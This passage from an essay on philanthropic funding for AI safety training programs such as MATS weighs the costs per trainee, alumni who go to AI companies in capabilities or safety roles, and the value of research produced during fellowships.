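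Better AI can also make paying for research more valuable. If an experienced researcher can produce three times as much with AI, the $80,000 buys three times as much research today. The value of training rises as much only if newcomers learn to use AI as well as experienced people do. This is a reason to move money from technical programs for beginners to training for engineers, scientists and policy staff with experience in another field, who may need less time to learn what they lack.

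### Alumni who join AI companies

Training costs philanthropists least when a rich employer pays the trainees' salaries afterwards, and AI companies are among the richest employers of safety researchers. Critics object that philanthropists are therefore training staff for the companies whose products they worry about.

Some alumni work directly on making AI more capable. In an earlier MATS survey, three alumni described themselves as "working/interning on AI capabilities." One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the main initial training of its models. Another worked there on both alignment and pretraining. The third was at an incubator for AI safety start-ups, which few people would call capabilities work. The distinction is also unclear for safety researchers, whose work can make a company's products easier to sell.

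MATS's main reply is that most of its alumni go into safety, where each new researcher makes a larger difference than in capabilities. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone from MATS wrote that eight alumni take safety roles for every one who takes a capabilities role. They thought one new safety researcher might do enough good to offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, because far fewer people work on safety, though they thought 10 could also be reasonable. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) had put the figure at 5 to 10. On any of these estimates, the alumni in capabilities roles do very little harm compared with the good done by those in safety roles.

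Another reader made a similar argument with invented numbers. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a program sends 500 people to each, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher falls from ten to seven, but the capabilities workforce also grows by 5%. This is an improvement only if that ratio matters more than how fast AI advances.

The objection is harder to answer if it extends to the companies' safety teams. A critic of Kidd's post on founders argued that efforts to grow the field mostly send talent to AI companies. In the critic's view, working there has led many safety researchers to understate the risks, and this has done more harm than their research has done good. Kidd replied that Anthropic's safety work has some value and that he would like more people doing it. He does not think AI companies doubling or tripling in size each year is good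 for the world, but he thinks it would be worse if their safety staff did not grow as fast. He also wants more people to work at advocacy groups and at nonprofits that audit AI companies.

In a hypothetical program, one of every nine alumni works on capabilities, four work on safety at AI companies and four work on safety elsewhere. If each safety worker outside the companies counts as +1 and the capabilities researcher as −1, the total depends heavily on how the four on company safety teams are counted.

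| Value of each safety researcher at an AI company | Total for nine alumni |
|---|---|
| +1 | +7 |
| 0 | +3 |
| −1 | −1 |

The single capabilities researcher makes little difference to any of these totals. MATS's eight-to-one figure therefore addresses the worry that alumni will abandon safety. People who think safety jobs at AI companies do harm would instead need to know the share of alumni who work at those companies in any role.

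A broader version of the objection is that efforts to bring people into AI safety are partly to blame for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that anyone who blames the movement for those companies should also credit it with the wider effort to prevent catastrophe. The grantmaker doubted that the world would have used much extra time well without that effort. The grantmaker also thought that today's programs could do little to speed up AI, because so much other money is now going into it.

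A donor who accepts the objection could still pay for training, but would have to choose programs by where their alumni go. One reader suggested asking whether a program mostly sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or to places that reward helping others understand what is happening. The donor would then have to expect other philanthropists or governments to pay more of the alumni's salaries, which weakens the case for training.

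### Research produced during training

Some programs both train people and produce research. MATS says its 446 fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers, or about one for every three fellows. Some of those papers may have come after the fellowship, and mentors would have written others without the fellows' help. But a donor who counts only the fellows' future careers will miss the value of this research.

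One way to account for a fellow's research is to subtract what the same research would have cost elsewhere from the cost of the program. Ten weeks of an existing researcher at $80,000 a year costs about $15,400. If a MATS fellow does half as much useful research, the work is worth about $7,700, and the training costs about $36,300 of the $44,000. If the fellow does as much as an established researcher, the training costs about $28,600. The value of the research a mentor gave up to supervise the fellow should be subtracted from the value of the fellow's work, and in some cases could cancel it out.

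Extensions are closer to ordinary research grants. MATS pays a stipend of $46,080 for a six-month extension, not counting housing and computing, while an existing researcher costs $40,000 for the same period, based on Holton and Yagudin's figures. At that price, it makes sense to judge an extension mainly by the research it produces.

Research organisations also train people. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Adam Kaufman says he enjoyed doing MATS at Redwood Research so much that he took time off university to stay. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, describes MATS and Redwood as two ways to get more technical safety research done. He finds it very unclear which has worked better, but considers MATS "at the very least competitive", and says that a rule of thumb that would have led people not to work on MATS early on has turned out badly wrong. His colleague Ryan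 Greenblatt thinks researchers should spend more time helping to bring people in, because doing so and doing research support each other.

The two aims can also conflict. Some of the employers Teichman interviewed wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but leave little time for research. Others found even a three-month fellowship too short to tell whether someone could work independently. To produce papers, a program should choose people who can already do research and give them longer. To find talent that employers have missed, it should take more people for less time and accept that many will publish nothing.
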